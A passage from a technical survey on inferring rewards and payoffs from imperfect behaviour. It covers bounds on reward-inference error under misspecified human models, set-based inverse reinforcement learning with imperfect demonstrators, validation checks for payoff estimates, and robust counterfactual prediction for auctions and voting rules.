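Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they too begin with a worst case. Suppose that actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, we can imagine a person who behaves almost exactly as the analyst assumes, except that under the true rewards their probability density has a tall, very narrow spike at each recorded action. The spikes add almost nothing to the total probability, so the person's behaviour is close to the model by the usual measure. But they greatly change the likelihood of the recorded data, so the analyst can infer a reward far from the true one.

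Such a person is very unlikely to exist, because their habits would have to match the very actions that the analyst happened to record. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition. Let θ be the unknown reward parameters, and suppose that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards by at least *c* everywhere. If $\pi^*$ is the true behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model and $\tilde\theta$ the estimate, then

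$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

The average on the right covers the states the person actually visits. A better model of the person therefore gives a smaller bound on the error.

For example, suppose that θ is the log-odds of choosing A over B and lies between −2 and 2, which makes *c* about 0.105. Under the true θ the person chooses A 60 percent of the time, but the assumed model predicts 55 percent. The KL divergence is 0.005, so the bound on the error in θ is about 0.31, compared with an actual error of 0.20.

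The guarantee is weaker for mistakes about planning. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes, but with two actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their bound is 4.4. The divergence from a model that gives both actions equal probability is never more than 0.69, so a bound of 4.4 provides no useful assurance.

In simulations, Hong and colleagues found errors much less severe than the worst case. They gave simulated agents in a grid world too much confidence in their control or too little concern for the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they also used agents that had not finished training. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the behaviour moved away from the assumed model. The partly trained agents did not improve during observation, so these experiments do not test inference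 from agents that are still learning.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then compared a series of assumed models ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation. The estimated landing site became more accurate as the assumed model approached the imitation. An analyst without a good model of the players cannot improve the assumed model so directly, but the result suggests that partial improvements are worthwhile.

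These findings are compatible with Skalse and Abate's. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the analyst had to find one number, such as the location of the landing site, and Hong and colleagues assume that only one answer fits best. Skalse and Abate allow the rewards to take almost any form, so a small mismatch can change the answer in many more ways. They also criticise measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two very similar sets of parameter values can produce opposite rankings of policies.

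### Bounding mistakes instead of modelling them

Recent work avoids some of these problems by assuming less about how mistakes arise. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use several imperfect demonstrators and an upper limit on each one's loss. They keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss is within the limit.

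The same idea applies to two people who play Row against different opponents. In both cases *v* = 2 and Row plays Up half the time, but the first opponent plays Left 80 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. The person facing the first opponent loses 0.3 a round, and the person facing the second loses 0.1.

| Assumed limits on the losses | *v* from the first player | *v* from the second player | *v* that fits both |
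|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 (exactly right) | 0.5 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 |
| 0.35 and 0.15 (cautious) | 0.38 to 2.13 | 1.75 to 3.25 | 1.75 to 2.13 |
| 0.2 and 0.05 (too strict) | 0.75 to 1.75 | 2.25 to 2.75 | None |

Neither player's behaviour reveals much alone, but together they give a narrow range because the players' errors point in opposite directions. If the limits are too strict, no value fits both players, and the analyst can tell that something is wrong. This check is not reliable, because if both players erred in the same direction, limits that were too strict could still leave a range that excludes the true value.

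Kim and colleagues prove that the set of rewards can become accurate even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards. They also construct cases in which two common alternatives, fitting a noisy-choice model with a separate rationality parameter for each demonstrator and relying on a ranking of the demonstrators, remain wrong by a fixed amount. Methods that maximise likelihood tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it is a mistake.

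A second result applies when a slightly different reward function would exactly explain a noisy expert's behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the inferred reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation error. The result covers an expert whose rationality parameter differs from the assumed one, but not an expert who never randomises.

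Weaker assumptions are safer but can leave the analyst with less information, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues found for no-regret learners.

### Checking an estimate without the true payoffs

Simulation is an easy first test. The analyst chooses some payoffs, simulates agents that follow the assumed behavioural model for as many rounds as the real record contains, and tries to recover the payoffs. If the estimates are scattered but improve with longer simulations, the real record is probably too short. If they stay wrong however long the simulation runs, either the behaviour does not determine the payoffs or the method has a fault. Another useful check is whether the method beats a guess that ignores the data, which the equilibrium methods failed to do in the generalised second-price auctions.

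The analyst should then simulate agents that break the assumptions, for instance by learning. In the Row and Column game, where the players circle, an equilibrium estimate from a short stretch of play can be anywhere from 1.25 to 5, although the true value is 2. This shows how large the error could be if the real agents are learning too.

With real data, a stricter test is to estimate payoffs from some games and predict behaviour in others. Holding out random rounds of the same game is not enough. The wrong estimate of *v* = 1.25, for example, fitted Row and Column's play perfectly until the payoffs changed. A company that has changed its reserve price in the past can fit the model to bids from before the change and predict the bids that followed. If the predictions are poor at first but improve over the following weeks, the bidders may have needed time to adjust. If they stay poor, the payoffs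 or the behavioural model are probably wrong. The analyst should also compare the predictions with those of a method that does not use payoffs. If the model does not predict better than that method, the test gives no evidence that the estimated payoffs are useful.

Another check is to estimate the payoffs under several behavioural models. If the estimates differ widely, the answer depends on an untested assumption. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods can share a mistake. Equilibrium, minimum regret and logit all gave that same wrong value of 1.25. In the auction experiment, all three methods for the generalised second-price format overestimated the three lowest values. It is therefore best to include models that make different kinds of assumption, such as one about regret and one about the order of actions.

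Because no single model is certain to be right, the analyst should report a set of payoffs for each of several tolerance levels instead of one estimate. An empty set means the tolerance is too small or the model is wrong in some other way. A set that is wide even at a low tolerance means the behaviour provides little information about the payoffs. The tolerance may also need to differ between agents. In the experiment, a limit of 10 percent regret would have suited the highest-value bidders but excluded the true values of many of the lowest-value ones.

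### Whether a decision survives small violations

A wide set of payoffs does not matter if every member of it leads to the same decision. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019), in *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, developed a way to test this. For each recorded action $d_j$, the analyst chooses a possible payoff parameter $\hat\theta_j$ and a possible action $\hat a_j$ under the new rules. The choices are acceptable if nobody's regret exceeds ε in either game:

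$$\max\big\{\text{Regret}^{\text{old}}(d_j,\hat\theta_j),\;\text{Regret}^{\text{new}}(\hat a_j,\hat\theta_j,\hat a_{-j})\big\}\le\varepsilon.$$

The analyst looks for the acceptable choices that give the best and worst results, measured by revenue or whatever else the decision is about. This allows for small mistakes in both the recorded behaviour and the response to the new rules.

The range can be wide. Suppose that two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and bid half their value in a first-price auction. The seller is considering a second-price auction, where the standard prediction is an average revenue of 0.33. Let ε be 0.01, which is 6 percent of a bidder's average earnings. In the first-price auction, a bidder whose true value is 0.14 below the inferred one loses only 0.01 by bidding as observed. In the second-price auction, a bidder who bids 0.14 below their value also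 loses only 0.01, because the lower bid changes their payoff only when the rival's bid falls between that bid and their value. If both bidders do this, revenue falls to 0.21. If their values are also 0.14 lower than the analyst inferred, it falls to about 0.12.

A small loss for each bidder can therefore mean a large loss for the seller. Peysakhovich and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,000 simulated bids, and these ranges were much wider than the margins of sampling error. Average regret in the auction experiment was between 10 and 20 percent, so a tolerance of 6 percent is not especially large.

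In another example, eleven people each report a preferred point on a line, and the group adopts either the median report or the average, with VCG payments under the average. Honesty is the best strategy under both rules, but Peysakhovich and colleagues found that the robustness of conclusions drawn from the reports differs greatly between the two. With the median, a false report usually changes nothing, so people lose almost nothing by misreporting and the analyst learns less from what they say. With the average, any false report changes what the person pays.

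The test can also show that the data are insufficient to answer a question. Suppose that three students all prefer school A to B and B to C, and their district gives as many students as possible their first choice. Some will list B first because they are afraid of ending up at C, and their lists will look the same as those of honest students who prefer B. If the district instead lets students choose in random order, the fearful students' lists will become more honest, while the honest students' lists will stay the same. An estimation method that returns a single answer may pick either explanation, whereas the robust range includes both even when ε is tiny.

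The results depend on which payoffs the analyst considers. In the auction example, Peysakhovich and colleagues found that raising the upper limit on the bidders' values made a large difference. Finding the exact range is NP-hard, even when the new game has only two players. Their practical algorithm repeatedly adjusts each $\hat\theta_j$ and $\hat a_j$ in response to the others. If it converges, no single adjustment within the tolerance would make the result more extreme, but several adjustments together might. If the algorithm finds an outcome in which the new rules do badly, the decision is fragile at that tolerance, but such an outcome may exist even when the algorithm doesn't find it.
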